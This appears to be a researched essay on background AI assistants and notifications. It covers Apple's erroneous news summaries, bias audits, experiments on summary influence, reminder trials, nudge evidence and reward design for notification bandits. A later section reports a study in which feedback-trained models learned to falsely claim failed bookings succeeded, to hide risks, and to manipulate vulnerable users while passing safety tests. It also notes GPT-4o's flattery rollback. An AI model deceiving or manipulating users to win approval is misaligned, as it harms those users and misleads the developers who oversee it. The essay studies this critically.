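The error that caused the most trouble came in December, in the week the feature launched in Britain. Some iPhones showed a notification under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was in custody over the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. According to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, the notification's other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. That probably made the false item more believable to readers who had already heard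 the other news.

The BBC complained to Apple, and Reporters Without Borders asked Apple to withdraw the feature. MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* noted that the summaries were on by default, though people could turn them off. Apple did not reply to the BBC until January 2025, when it promised an update that would make the software's role clearer. Critics thought this was not enough, and a Washington Post columnist reported another error in a summary of his own newspaper's alerts. Later that month Apple suspended summaries for all news and entertainment apps, as BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported. Summaries continued in other apps, now in italics. Apple also added a warning that "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines", as quoted in iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification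 summaries for news and entertainment*.

News summaries returned with iOS 26 in September 2025. Users could now turn summaries on separately for news and entertainment, for communication and social apps, and for everything else. Apple added a red warning for anyone who turned on the news and entertainment category, in addition to the subtitle on each news summary. Apple said little about what it had changed in the model.

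A test version that summer had condensed five news items into "Cannabis smells everywhere; Ozzy Osbourne's influence on heavy metal; smell and age intelligence". heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* attributes such summaries to the software having too little material. A news alert is already a summary, and the software shortens it again without opening the article, so it can't check what an ambiguous alert means.

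In 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*, Ryan Christoffel reports noticing about one inaccurate summary a week in iOS 18 but, after a month of normal use, could recall none since the feature's return. This is encouraging but weak evidence that errors have become rarer. It comes from one person, and readers usually notice a wrong summary by opening the original, which summaries are meant to make unnecessary.

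The BBC could complain because the false line carried its name and people shared screenshots of it. Joe is in a worse position because he can see the message he sent but not the summary on his friend's lock screen. If the friend seems oddly apologetic on Saturday, Joe can't tell why. Apple's suspension never covered personal messages.

### The February 2026 audit

In *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates technology companies, looked for patterns that nobody would find by checking summaries one at a time. It built an app on the framework that gives outside developers access to Apple's on-device model, and gave the model texts written for the test.

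The researchers wrote four versions of each of 200 invented news stories that stated the main character's ethnicity. They had the model summarise every version ten times, which gave 8,000 summaries. The model kept the ethnicity in 53% of summaries when the character was White, 64% when the character was Black, and over 80% when the character was Hispanic or Asian. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* reports 86% for Hispanic characters and 89% for Asian characters.

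Here the model left out detail unevenly. A summary that says "an Asian man" and one that says only "a man" when the story is about a White man are both accurate, and a grader who saw either one alone would not mark it down. The pattern appears only when someone compares many versions of the same story, so a test that grades each summary separately, as Apple's did in 2024, can't detect it.

In the other tests, the model added details that weren't in the original text. The researchers wrote more than 70,000 short scenarios about two people with different jobs, followed by a "he" or "she" that could refer to either. An accurate summary would have kept the ambiguity. In 77% of cases, the model assigned the pronoun to one person, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes, such as making the nurse "she" and the surgeon "he". Choosing at random would have matched the stereotype about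 half the time.

Another 900 ambiguous scenarios covered other social characteristics, including age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. In one, two clients had taken a test and one had tested positive, but the text didn't say which. The summary gave the positive result to the client described as gay. Apple's model made an unsupported association like this in 15% of the scenarios, and 72% of these associations followed a stereotype. Google's Gemma3-1B, which is about a third of the size, did so in 6% of the same scenarios, and 59% of its associations followed a stereotype. That is roughly 97 stereotyped associations for Apple's model and 32 for Google's, so even a smaller model can make this mistake less often than Apple's did.

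All the audit's scenarios were constructed, and AppleInsider quotes its statement that they were "not naturalistic notifications". AppleInsider considers the ambiguous pronouns the audit's biggest flaw, since real messages may seldom contain them. The 15% is therefore the model's failure rate on a test designed to make it fail, and is weak evidence of how many everyday notifications are wrong. This objection applies less to the ethnicity result. The four versions differed only in the character's ethnicity, so comparing them is informative even though the stories were invented. How often the result matters on a real phone still depends on how many messages mention anyone's ethnicity.

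The audit also describes a model Apple has since replaced. In 2026, Apple announced a third generation of its models, built with Google and including a new 3-billion-parameter model for devices. iOS 27 followed in September, with what *Apple Intelligence has 20+ brand new features in iOS 27* (Christoffel, 2026) calls the next generation of Apple Intelligence. The new models may do better or worse on the same scenarios.

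### How far summaries move their readers

Two recent experiments tested whether slanted summaries affect the people who read them. Both were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their hypotheses before collecting any data.

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order. Four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Some participants saw only these results, while others also saw a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle of the page, that emphasised either the benefits or the harms. Because the summary contained nothing that wasn't elsewhere on the page, any effect had to come from selection, emphasis and wording.

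Participants then answered questions on six-point scales. The table shows the average difference from people who saw no summary. Negative numbers mean answers were closer to the harm side, and *d* is the size of the difference divided by the typical spread of people's answers.

| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the topic | +0.38 (*d* = 0.25) | −0.40 (*d* = 0.27) |
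| Intention to act | +0.15 (not significant) | −0.35 (*d* = 0.21) |
| Policy support | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.34 (*d* = 0.23) |

These effects are small but not trivial. With a *d* of 0.25, the average person who saw a benefit summary had a more favourable attitude than about 60% of the people who saw none. The two kinds of summary together had a statistically significant effect on all three outcomes, but benefit summaries alone had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference when they directly compared the strength of the two kinds, so the results don't show that warnings persuade better than praise.

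Whether a page had a summary mattered more than where the summary appeared. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes slightly more than those in the middle, but the difference was clear only for harm summaries. Placement had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. Benefit summaries had more influence on people who knew little about the topic and on people who generally trusted AI more.

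In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the order more strictly. They asked 278 people to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants rated each product three times: after reading the seller's description, after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and after reading whichever of those two they had not yet seen. The researchers took the summaries from Amazon and edited each by hand into a positive and a negative version, so that "easy to use" in one became "difficult to use" in the other.

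On average, a summary moved people's attitudes 0.64 points on a five-point scale towards its verdict. By the study's estimates, a summary moved attitudes by about 0.89 points if people read it before the reviews, but only 0.39 if they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either order. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones, although this may partly be because people who already liked a product from the seller's description had little room to move up the scale.

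The researchers found no significant overall difference in influence between the summaries and the reviews, although they had expected the summaries to be more influential. When the two disagreed, people moved further towards the reviews. One participant wrote that they "listen to people over AI".

After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. They ranked the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but it had moved their ratings more than the reviews had in 27–28%. The researchers call this *unrecognised reliance*, meaning that people underestimate how much a summary has influenced them. This differs from trusting AI too much, because these participants were already sceptical of the summaries and their scepticism did not fully protect them.

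This finding needs some caution because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and they asked which source was helpful, not which had changed the participant's mind. A person can reasonably find a summary unhelpful and still be influenced by it, especially if it came first. Participants did have some sense of what influenced them, since the sources they ranked higher tended to have moved them more, though the correlation was modest (about 0.23).

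Both experiments also used summaries more one-sided than a typical product would show, but another test suggests that ordinary summaries can influence people too. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. The researchers attribute this to the positive slant the models introduced. Alessa and colleagues more often found models toning down praise in reviews, so the direction of the slant seems to vary with the model and the material.

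A summary can also influence people by making them less likely to change their minds. In an experiment with 144 people, *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) found that AI summaries made the two sides of polarised online discussions look more balanced than they were, so readers changed their opinions less. When the software instead showed what percentage of commenters agreed, readers conformed more to the majority. The same discussion therefore affected readers differently depending on which of its features the software reported.

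None of these experiments tested phone notifications. The two preregistered ones measured only what people thought or intended shortly after reading, so they can't show whether anyone bought the camera or gave up raw milk, or whether the change in attitude lasted.

The effect could be weaker or stronger on a phone than in these experiments. The owner knows Joe and may remember that he grumbles about every restaurant, whereas few of Xu's participants can have had such a good reason to discount what they read. But the summary nearly always comes first on a lock screen, and in the shopping experiment it had the most influence when it came first. Participants in that experiment also had to read the reviews afterwards, so they had a chance to correct any misleading impression the summary had given them. The owner doesn't have to open the chat, so a reply apologising to Joe can go out before anyone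 has read that he was happy to come.

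## How much reminders and suggestions change behaviour

When a phone tells its owner that they have a free hour before it rains and they go for a walk, the message may not be the reason, because people with a free hour on a dry evening often go for a walk anyway. The assistant sends these messages on evenings when a walk is already likely, so people would walk more on those evenings even if they never read the messages. Comparing evenings with and without a message therefore would not show whether the message made a difference.

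### How a micro-randomised trial isolates one message

Researchers get round this problem by randomising whether a message goes out. An ordinary randomised trial randomises each person once. Half the participants get an app, and researchers compare the two groups months later to measure the effect of the whole app. In a micro-randomised trial, everybody has the app. At each moment when a message might help, called a decision point, software randomly decides whether to send one and then records what the person does next. Over hundreds of decision points, the moments with and without a message should have much the same mix of weather, moods and free evenings, so any consistent difference in what people do next comes from the message.

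*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) explains the method using HeartSteps, a phone app that suggested short bursts of activity to sedentary adults. The trial enrolled 44 people, and the analysis included 37 of them. Each participant wore a step-counting wristband and chose five times of day when the app might send a suggestion, such as around the commute, lunch or the end of dinner. Over 42 days, that made 210 decision points per person.

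At each of these moments, the software had a 30% chance of suggesting a walk of two to five minutes, a 30% chance of suggesting a minute or two of movement such as stretching, and a 40% chance of sending nothing. It tailored the suggestion to the weather, the place and the time. It skipped the random choice if the person seemed to be driving, was already walking, or had switched suggestions off for a few hours, and the analysis excludes those cases.

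The outcome was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. The researchers thought that five or even fifteen minutes would give people too little time to act, while over a full hour the ordinary variation in walking might hide the effect of a brief stretch. The effect they wanted to estimate is:

*β* = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)]

Here *Y*(1) is the number of steps a person would take in the half hour after a suggestion, *Y*(0) is the number they would take without one, and E is the average over all the moments when the software could have either sent a suggestion or not. Only one of the two numbers can be observed for any half hour, so the researchers compared moments when the software randomly sent a suggestion with moments when it randomly didn't. Step counts are very uneven, with many near zero and a few in the thousands, so the researchers used the logarithms of the counts, which lets the difference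 be expressed as a percentage.

On average, a suggestion increased steps over the next half hour by 14%, or about 35 steps on top of the usual 253. This average is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1% to +31%. Suggestions to walk increased steps by 24%, or 59 steps, while suggestions to stretch or stand had no detectable effect on steps.

These figures measure the effect of sending a suggestion, whether or not anyone read it. In pilot testing, participants missed about one suggestion a day because their phone was in a bag or coat pocket. The team therefore set the probability of sending so that people would get about three a day, expecting them to see two. If unseen suggestions do nothing, the average effect of a seen one is about 1.5 times the measured effect. Even so, three suggestions a day at 35 steps each add up to 105 steps, or about a minute of walking.

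The effect after the half hour ends is also uncertain. Qian and colleagues point out that someone who walks in response to a suggestion may walk less later. The walk at 19:40 might replace one the owner would have taken the next morning, but it would still count as a gain in a trial that stopped measuring at 20:10.

### Novelty wears off

The effect also declined steeply over time. On the first day of HeartSteps, a suggestion increased steps over the next half hour by 66%. Qian and colleagues estimate that the increase was only 16% by the middle of the six weeks. They modelled the effect on the logarithm of step count as a straight line over time, which reaches zero after about four weeks. By the last day, the line implies that suggestions *reduced* walking by about a fifth, but this is probably an artifact of assuming a straight line. The decline itself is clear (*p* = 0.005).

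The usual explanation is habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they encounter it and may eventually stop noticing it. In HeartSteps, boredom with the content or irritation at the interruptions could have produced the same decline.

VALENTINE was a six-month trial of an app and text messages for patients in cardiac rehabilitation. *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* (Atluri, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) analyses 70,552 random draws that determined whether 108 of the patients were sent a text at a given time. In the first 30 days, a text increased steps over the next hour by 17% among patients wearing a Fitbit and by 10% among those wearing an Apple Watch, though the second figure could be due to chance. At the end of the trial, however, patients who had the app and texts could walk no further in six minutes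 than patients in the comparison group, according to *A randomized trial of a mobile health intervention to augment cardiac rehabilitation*.

A larger trial found little or no effect on walking. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (Golbus, 2026) reports 187,517 random draws among 287 people with high blood pressure, who received about one notification a day for six months. Notifications about activity increased steps in the next hour by an estimated 1%, with a confidence interval from −2% to +4%. That interval rules out an average effect as large as the one in HeartSteps. Participants already walked about 7,400 steps a day, so they may have had less room to improve than sedentary adults.

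The same trial sent notifications encouraging people to look up low-salt alternatives in the app. App use in the next hour nearly doubled, and searches for low-salt foods more than doubled, but participants reported no more low-salt choices over the next 24 hours. Changing a meal takes more effort than opening an app, since it means shopping, cooking and possibly persuading a family. Measuring only app use would therefore have overstated the notifications' effect on what people ate.

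Developers have tried to slow the decline in several ways. A second HeartSteps trial used an algorithm that sent fewer suggestions to anyone whose response was weakening, in the hope that rest would restore the effect. A third version pairs suggestions with something pleasant and measures attitudes to activity, because, as *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains, how people feel about exercise seems to be a better predictor of whether they keep it up than short bursts of walking are. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes the most recent HeartSteps trial for cardiac patients, in which participants have a 50% chance of receiving an activity suggestion at only two points each day, for an average of one a day instead of three.

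### Timing, and messages that a language model writes

The largest recent trial tested whether software that learns which message to send, and when, works better than simpler methods. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days. One group received no messages, and the other three received messages from the same bank of 155 prewritten ones. Software picked the message and the time of day at random for the first of these three groups. It followed fixed rules for the second, based on a survey about what stopped each person exercising. An algorithm chose the message and time for the third, adjusting both to the person's responses.

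The analysis covers 7,711 people who averaged under 8,000 steps a day and had recorded enough data. The table shows the change in daily steps compared with the group that received no messages.

| How the software chose messages | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +78 (not significant) | +63 (not significant) |
| Fixed rules from a survey | +58 (not significant) | +75 (not significant) |
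| Learned from responses | +296 | +210 |

An extra 296 steps a day is about 5% of what these people walked before the trial, or around three minutes of walking. In the first month, the learning algorithm clearly outperformed both other methods. In the second, it still did better than sending no messages, but its lead over the other two methods was no longer statistically significant. Lee and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version that long-term retention "remains a challenge".

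The group that received no messages also walked more, with its average rising from roughly 5,600 steps a day to 6,050 in the first month, a bigger increase than the best messages added. People enrolled between February and June, so better weather may have helped, and so may knowing they were in a study. A company that sent everyone messages and compared their steps before and after would have credited this increase to its notifications.

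PEARL can't show how much of the benefit came from timing, because the algorithm also chose the content. In VALENTINE, the time of day, the day of the week and the use of the patient's name made no consistent difference. This may be because patients had chosen all four possible times themselves, so few of them were bad moments. In HeartSteps, walking suggestions worked better when people were at home or at work than elsewhere, which hints that place matters, although the result only just reached significance (*p* = 0.049).

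There is still little evidence on whether messages written by language models change behaviour. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), one algorithm chose the type of message and a language model worded it for the person. People rated messages about the benefits of activity above messages about the downsides of inactivity, so the choice of type mattered even when a model personalised the language. These ratings don't show whether people became more active. *Large language models for promoting physical activity* (Silacci, Boldi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of conversational assistants and found that the assistants engaged people, but that there was little evidence of a lasting increase in measured activity.

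Tundra Space's *Enhancing Physical Activity With LLM-Generated Coaching Prompts* describes a pilot that comes closer to testing a background assistant. The plan was to send 50 people daily texts, either generic or personalised by a language model, and to read their activity from their phones' health data. Its listed completion date was 1 December 2026. However, the texts run for only 14 days, and in HeartSteps suggestions were probably still having some effect at that point.

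### Why estimates of nudges disagree

Researchers have long disagreed about how well nudges in general work, with estimates ranging from a substantial effect to none. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* reports that a 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues pooled over 440 effect sizes from more than 200 studies. The average effect was *d* = 0.43, which would put the average nudged person ahead of about 67% of people who had not been nudged.

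Mertens and colleagues also detected moderate publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish successful experiments and leave out failed ones. In reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) called this bias "the real headline" and found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for it. A second reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), disputed the idea that nudges work reliably wherever people try them.

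Publication bias can make nudges look much more effective than they are. Suppose the true effect of a nudge is *d* = 0.1, and many teams test it with 50 people in each group. Their estimates will have a standard error of about 0.2, so an estimate must exceed about 0.39 to be statistically significant. Only about 7% of the teams will get one that high, and if only those teams publish, the published average will be about 0.48, nearly five times the true effect. With 5,000 people in each group, almost every team would get a significant result, and the published average would be close to 0.1.

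*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers every trial run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies, typically by rewording a letter or an email. The 126 trials, including the failures, involved 23 million people. The nudges raised the share of people who did the encouraged thing by 1.4 percentage points. In the academic papers used for comparison, the increase was 8.7 points.

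DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication combined with small samples explains about 70% of the gap, or about 5 of the 7.3 points. Differences between the nudges explain most of the rest. For example, academics more often had someone deliver the nudge in person, while government agencies mostly had to send letters. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the nudge units' results, most guessed too high, but people who ran nudges for a living were almost exactly right.

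The two corrections conflict less than they seem to. The increase of 1.4 percentage points was 8% in relative terms, so about 17.5% of people took the encouraged action without a nudge and 18.9% with one. On the scale that Mertens and colleagues used, this is a *d* of about 0.05. An effect that small is easy to detect among millions of people but almost impossible to distinguish from zero in a set of small, selectively published studies. The nudge units' result is also the better guide for a background assistant, which sends short texts to very large numbers of people. A single owner would struggle to notice such an effect, but among 10 million owners, 140,000 more people would take the suggested action.

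### Reminding people of what they already want

An average of 1.4 points can also conceal large differences between people. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a recent review, concludes that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option it promotes. For example, a reminder at the right moment is enough for someone who means to take a pill at eight but forgets. If they have decided against the pill, the notification would have to change their mind, which is hard to do in a dozen words.

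People with the firmest intentions may not need a reminder, because they will act without one. Reminders should therefore help most when people want to do something but probably wouldn't do it unprompted. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) examines baseline motivation as one reason nudges work less well than expected when organisations roll them out widely. A pilot that recruits keen volunteers will tend to overstate the message's effect on everyone else.

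The paper's other reason is substitution, in which people use the promoted route to do something they would have done anyway. If a phone offers a button for booking a flu vaccination, many people who press it might otherwise have called the clinic. The button's statistics would include all of them, even though the number of people vaccinated would barely change.

The results of the step trials, HeartSteps and PEARL, apply only partly to a general background assistant. Everyone in the trials had joined a study of physical activity, and most presumably wanted to walk more. A background assistant might suggest a walk to a phone's owner who has never expressed that wish. If the owner doesn't want to walk more, the suggestion will probably have a smaller effect than in the trials. The effect might be larger for a reminder to leave for a dinner that the owner has already agreed to attend.

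### Competing messages

The effect of a suggestion also depends on what other notifications a person receives. Qian and colleagues stress that a micro-randomised trial measures the effect of one more message given the schedule around it. The same suggestion might work well for someone who gets one every other day but do nothing for someone who gets four a day and has stopped looking at them. HeartSteps kept the odds of sending a suggestion constant throughout, so it can't show how many suggestions would have been best.

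Other experiments have changed how all of a person's notifications are delivered. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), put an app on the phones of 237 people in India. After a normal week, the app delivered each person's notifications in one of four ways for two weeks: as usual, in a batch every hour, in three batches a day (at 9:00, 15:00 and 21:00), or never. Participants could still open any app to check for messages. The table gives their average answers to questions they answered every evening. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from usual delivery.

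| Measure | As usual | Hourly | Three a day | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention (1–5) | 2.52 | 2.40 | 2.08* | 2.59 |
| Good mood (1–7) | 5.42 | 5.58 | 5.83* | 5.35 |
| Stress (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.42* | 2.94 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.89 | 3.17* |
| Feeling of missing notifications (1–7) | 2.74 | 3.23 | 3.62* | 3.47* |
| Phone unlocks per day | 57 | 50 | 37* | 46 |

Receiving notifications in three batches a day improved people's attention and mood and reduced their stress, even though they worried more about missing something. Hourly batches did little except make people feel less interrupted. Receiving no notifications made people more anxious and didn't improve their attention, perhaps because wondering about missed messages distracted them. Participants couldn't change the app's settings, which may have made this worse. Attention did improve in an earlier study where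 people silenced their own phones and could undo it at any time.

There is reason for some caution about these results. Fitz and colleagues left out 108 people who had answered too few surveys, though dropout was similar across the groups. They also tested more than twenty outcomes without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so a few of the statistically significant results could be due to chance. But the benefits form a consistent pattern, and participants' expectations probably didn't cause them, since people who looked back on the study weeks later reported no such improvements. They also greatly underestimated how many notifications they received, and wanted only about half as many as they thought they were getting.

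Batching works best for messages that can wait, such as most of a group chat. The phone prepared its walk message at 19:40, but the three-a-day schedule would have delayed it until 21:00, when the rain began.

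## What the assistant learns to maximise, and for whom

The assistant that sent the walk message at 19:40 also recorded whether the owner tapped the message, swiped it away, ignored it or went out. That response affects what the assistant does on the next free evening. Over time, the messages come to depend on what counts as a success. The provider usually decides that, and may have interests of its own.

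### How the loop runs

The software repeatedly sends a message, records the response and updates its *policy*, the rule that determines which message it sends in which circumstances. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes a notification service that works this way and "continuously evolves from user responses".

To learn from a response, the software has to turn it into a number, called the *reward*. Taps are the easiest response to use because the phone registers them instantly and they look the same in every app. A later action, such as going for a walk or booking a train, is closer to the purpose of the message, but it takes longer to observe and may have other causes. The phone can't observe whether its owner is still glad of the message a week later.

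Declining a suggestion can reveal more than the owner intended. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, give the example of an assistant that suggests a run and may learn something about the person's physical state when they decline. Several declined walks in a row might point to an injury. Software designed only to improve the timing of its suggestions would then be producing a guess about the owner's health.

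### A bandit with three wordings

A *bandit* is one of the simplest algorithms for this kind of learning. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide their coins between trying them all and playing the one that has paid best so far. Suppose the phone has three wordings of the walk message instead of three machines:

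- A: "You have a free hour. Rain starts at 21:00"
- B: "Time for a quick walk before the rain?"
- C: "Your evening may need a rethink"

A tap earns a reward of 1 and any other response earns 0. The phone keeps an average reward for each wording. Nine times in ten it sends the wording with the highest average, and one time in ten it picks among the three at random, in case an early run of bad luck has hidden a good one. After each message it updates the average for that wording:

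new average = old average + (reward − old average) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of times the phone has sent that wording, including this time. Suppose it has sent each wording ten times, and the owner has tapped A once, B twice and C four times. The averages are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so the phone will send C next with a probability of about 93%. If the owner ignores it, C's average drops only to 0.36. The owner would have to ignore C ten times in a row for its average to fall to B's 0.2.

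Now suppose that the phone could also see whether the owner went for a walk, and that in the long run the three wordings would perform as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| Wording | Owner taps | Owner goes for a walk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% |
| B | 15% | 22% |
| C | 40% | 8% |

Wording C gets taps because it leaves out the information, so the owner has to open the message to understand it. Wording A gets few taps because it is complete, so the owner has no reason to tap after reading it. A bandit rewarded for taps settles on C, which produces about 38 taps and 9 walks per 100 messages. The same algorithm rewarded for walks settles on B, which produces about 16 taps and 21 walks per 100.

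A tap is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. It may have been a reasonable proxy before the learning started, if people tended to tap on messages they found useful. But the algorithm searches for whatever earns taps, including wording that isn't useful, so the proxy gets worse as the search continues. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the blood-pressure trial, a bandit rewarded for app use would have treated the low-salt notifications as successful, although participants reported no more low-salt choices.

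Walks are a better proxy than taps for the owner's benefit, but they are still imperfect. An owner with a sore knee or a letter from the bank to answer might have been better off at home.

Rewarding taps also makes it impossible for the phone to learn when to send nothing. If silence is a fourth option, its average reward is always zero, because nobody can tap a message that was never sent. Any wording that has been tapped even once averages more than that. The obvious fix is to subtract something for each dismissal, say 0.25. If the owner dismisses every message they don't tap, A now averages −0.125 and B about −0.06, so the phone learns to prefer silence to these two informative messages. It still sends C, the teaser, which averages +0.25.

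### When the reward is a person's approval

A bandit that chooses among three fixed wordings can do only limited harm, but a language model can write any message, so it may find ways of earning approval that its developers never thought of. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, when developers were becoming interested in training models directly on users' thumbs-up ratings, which are free to collect.

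The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all the test conversations. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. They trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In one set of conversations, the user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the error and tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted it, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another set, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and the assistant learned to leave out the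 harms.

The most worrying result came from therapy-style conversations. Only some of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful wishes, and their background notes contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful wishes, while still giving everyone else sound advice. This would barely change an average over all users, but 2% of 10 million phone owners is 200,000 people.

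Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

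These experiments show what such a reward can produce, but not how often this happens in products. The users were simulated, the model was small even by 2024 standards, and the researchers called the set-up with the risky decisions unrealistic.

Real products have since had a milder version of the problem. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to serve users' well-being, points out that OpenAI has had to roll back updates that made its models too flattering. After the best-known case, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the flattery.

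*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed what people write about flattery from ChatGPT and found that many consider it a deliberate business decision to keep them engaged. Only about 0.05% of the discussion blamed training on human feedback. The users may be wrong about the intention, because a model trained on ratings can learn to flatter people even if nobody wanted it to, but someone still chose to train it on ratings.

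Of all these results, the false booking may be the most relevant to background assistants. The model could be rewarded for lying because users couldn't see what the tool had done. A phone's owner sees even less, because the wordings the assistant rejected and the messages it withheld never appear on the screen.

### Hypernudge

In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2017) uses the term *hypernudges* for nudges that software keeps adjusting to the person, and describes them as "nimble, unobtrusive and highly potent". She gives the navigation in Google Maps as an example and compares it with a speed hump. Drivers are free to disobey both. A speed hump slows every vehicle in the same way, including an ambulance responding to an emergency. Google Maps suggests a turn and, if the driver ignores it, works out a new route from the car's new position and the current traffic.

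Yeung describes three flows of data that keep a hypernudge up to date, and a background assistant could have all three. The owner's behaviour changes what the owner sees next, so a walk taken after a message on Tuesday makes a similar message on Thursday more likely. The data also go back to the company, which can store them and use them for other purposes. Finally, trends across the population change what each person sees, so if thousands of other owners tap on a particular wording, this owner may get it too.

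Yeung is mainly concerned about who does the steering. In a Google search, paid listings come first, followed by results in an order that Google's software has chosen, and few people look beyond the first page or two. Yeung argues that this arrangement guides people in ways that suit Google's advertising business. The scale adds to the concern, because a change to one company's algorithm can affect millions of people at once, while a speed hump affects only one or two vehicles at a time.

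In *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge*, the economist Stuart Mills (2022) questions how much the term "hypernudge" adds to "nudge", and points out that personalisation does not need big data. In one American study, high-school students received text messages about their applications for financial aid. The messages reminded them to start the application, finish it or check their documents, depending on how far they had got. A short script did this, and hardly anyone would call it a hypernudge. Nudge theorists also already knew that people differ, so a nudge that helps most of them can hurt the rest, which is the reason for personalising.

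Mills keeps the term but proposes a narrower meaning, in which a hypernudge is a *system* of nudges that changes over time in response to feedback. It differs from the text messages in how fast it changes and how many sources of data it uses. By this definition, the walk message alone is just a nudge, if it is even that, while the system that worded it, timed it and will revise it is a hypernudge. Mills adds that such systems burden people, who have to work out how to avoid the nudges, try to understand them, and put up with being experimented on. The bandit runs a small experiment of this sort when it chooses one message in ten at random.

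Mills's definition seems more useful, because it leaves open how strong a hypernudge is. Yeung calls the power of hypernudging "extraordinarily strong", but the evidence from exercise apps doesn't support that. In PEARL, the trial with Fitbit users, messages from a learning algorithm worked better than random ones, but even in the first month they added only about three minutes of walking a day. Yeung's point about scale still holds, because a small effect on each of millions of people can be worth a lot to a company.

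The Google Maps example also makes hypernudges look more benign than some of them are, because the driver entered the destination and every correction serves it. When an assistant influences how its owner spends a free evening, no one has specified a goal for that evening.

### The threshold when the provider gains too

The intervention threshold lets us calculate how a provider's interest affects the number of messages. The threshold of 0.25 for the walk message came from a gain of 6 and a loss of 2, both based only on the owner's interests.

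Suppose that every delivered message is worth 1 to the provider, perhaps because it brings people back to an app that shows ads, and that the software adds this to the owner's gains and losses. A wanted message now counts as a gain of 6 + 1 = 7, and an unwanted one as a loss of 2 − 1 = 1. The threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 7), or 1/8, so the assistant interrupts on much weaker evidence. At exactly this threshold, seven in eight messages are unwanted, compared with three in four at the old one.

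With *v* for the provider's gain from each delivered message, and *B* and *C* for the owner's gain and cost as before, the general formula is:

*p*\* = (*C* − *v*) / (*C* + *B*)

The provider's gain, *v*, cancels out of the denominator because it makes wanted messages better by as much as it makes unwanted ones less bad. Once *v* reaches *C*, the threshold is zero and the software sends every message. The effect is much weaker if the provider earns money only from messages the owner wanted, for example through a commission on bookings the owner is happy with.

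| What the provider gains | Cost of an unwanted message | Gain from a wanted message | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 1 per wanted message | 2 | 7 | 0.22 |
| 1 per delivered message | 1 | 7 | 0.125 |
| 2 per delivered message | 0 | 8 | 0 |

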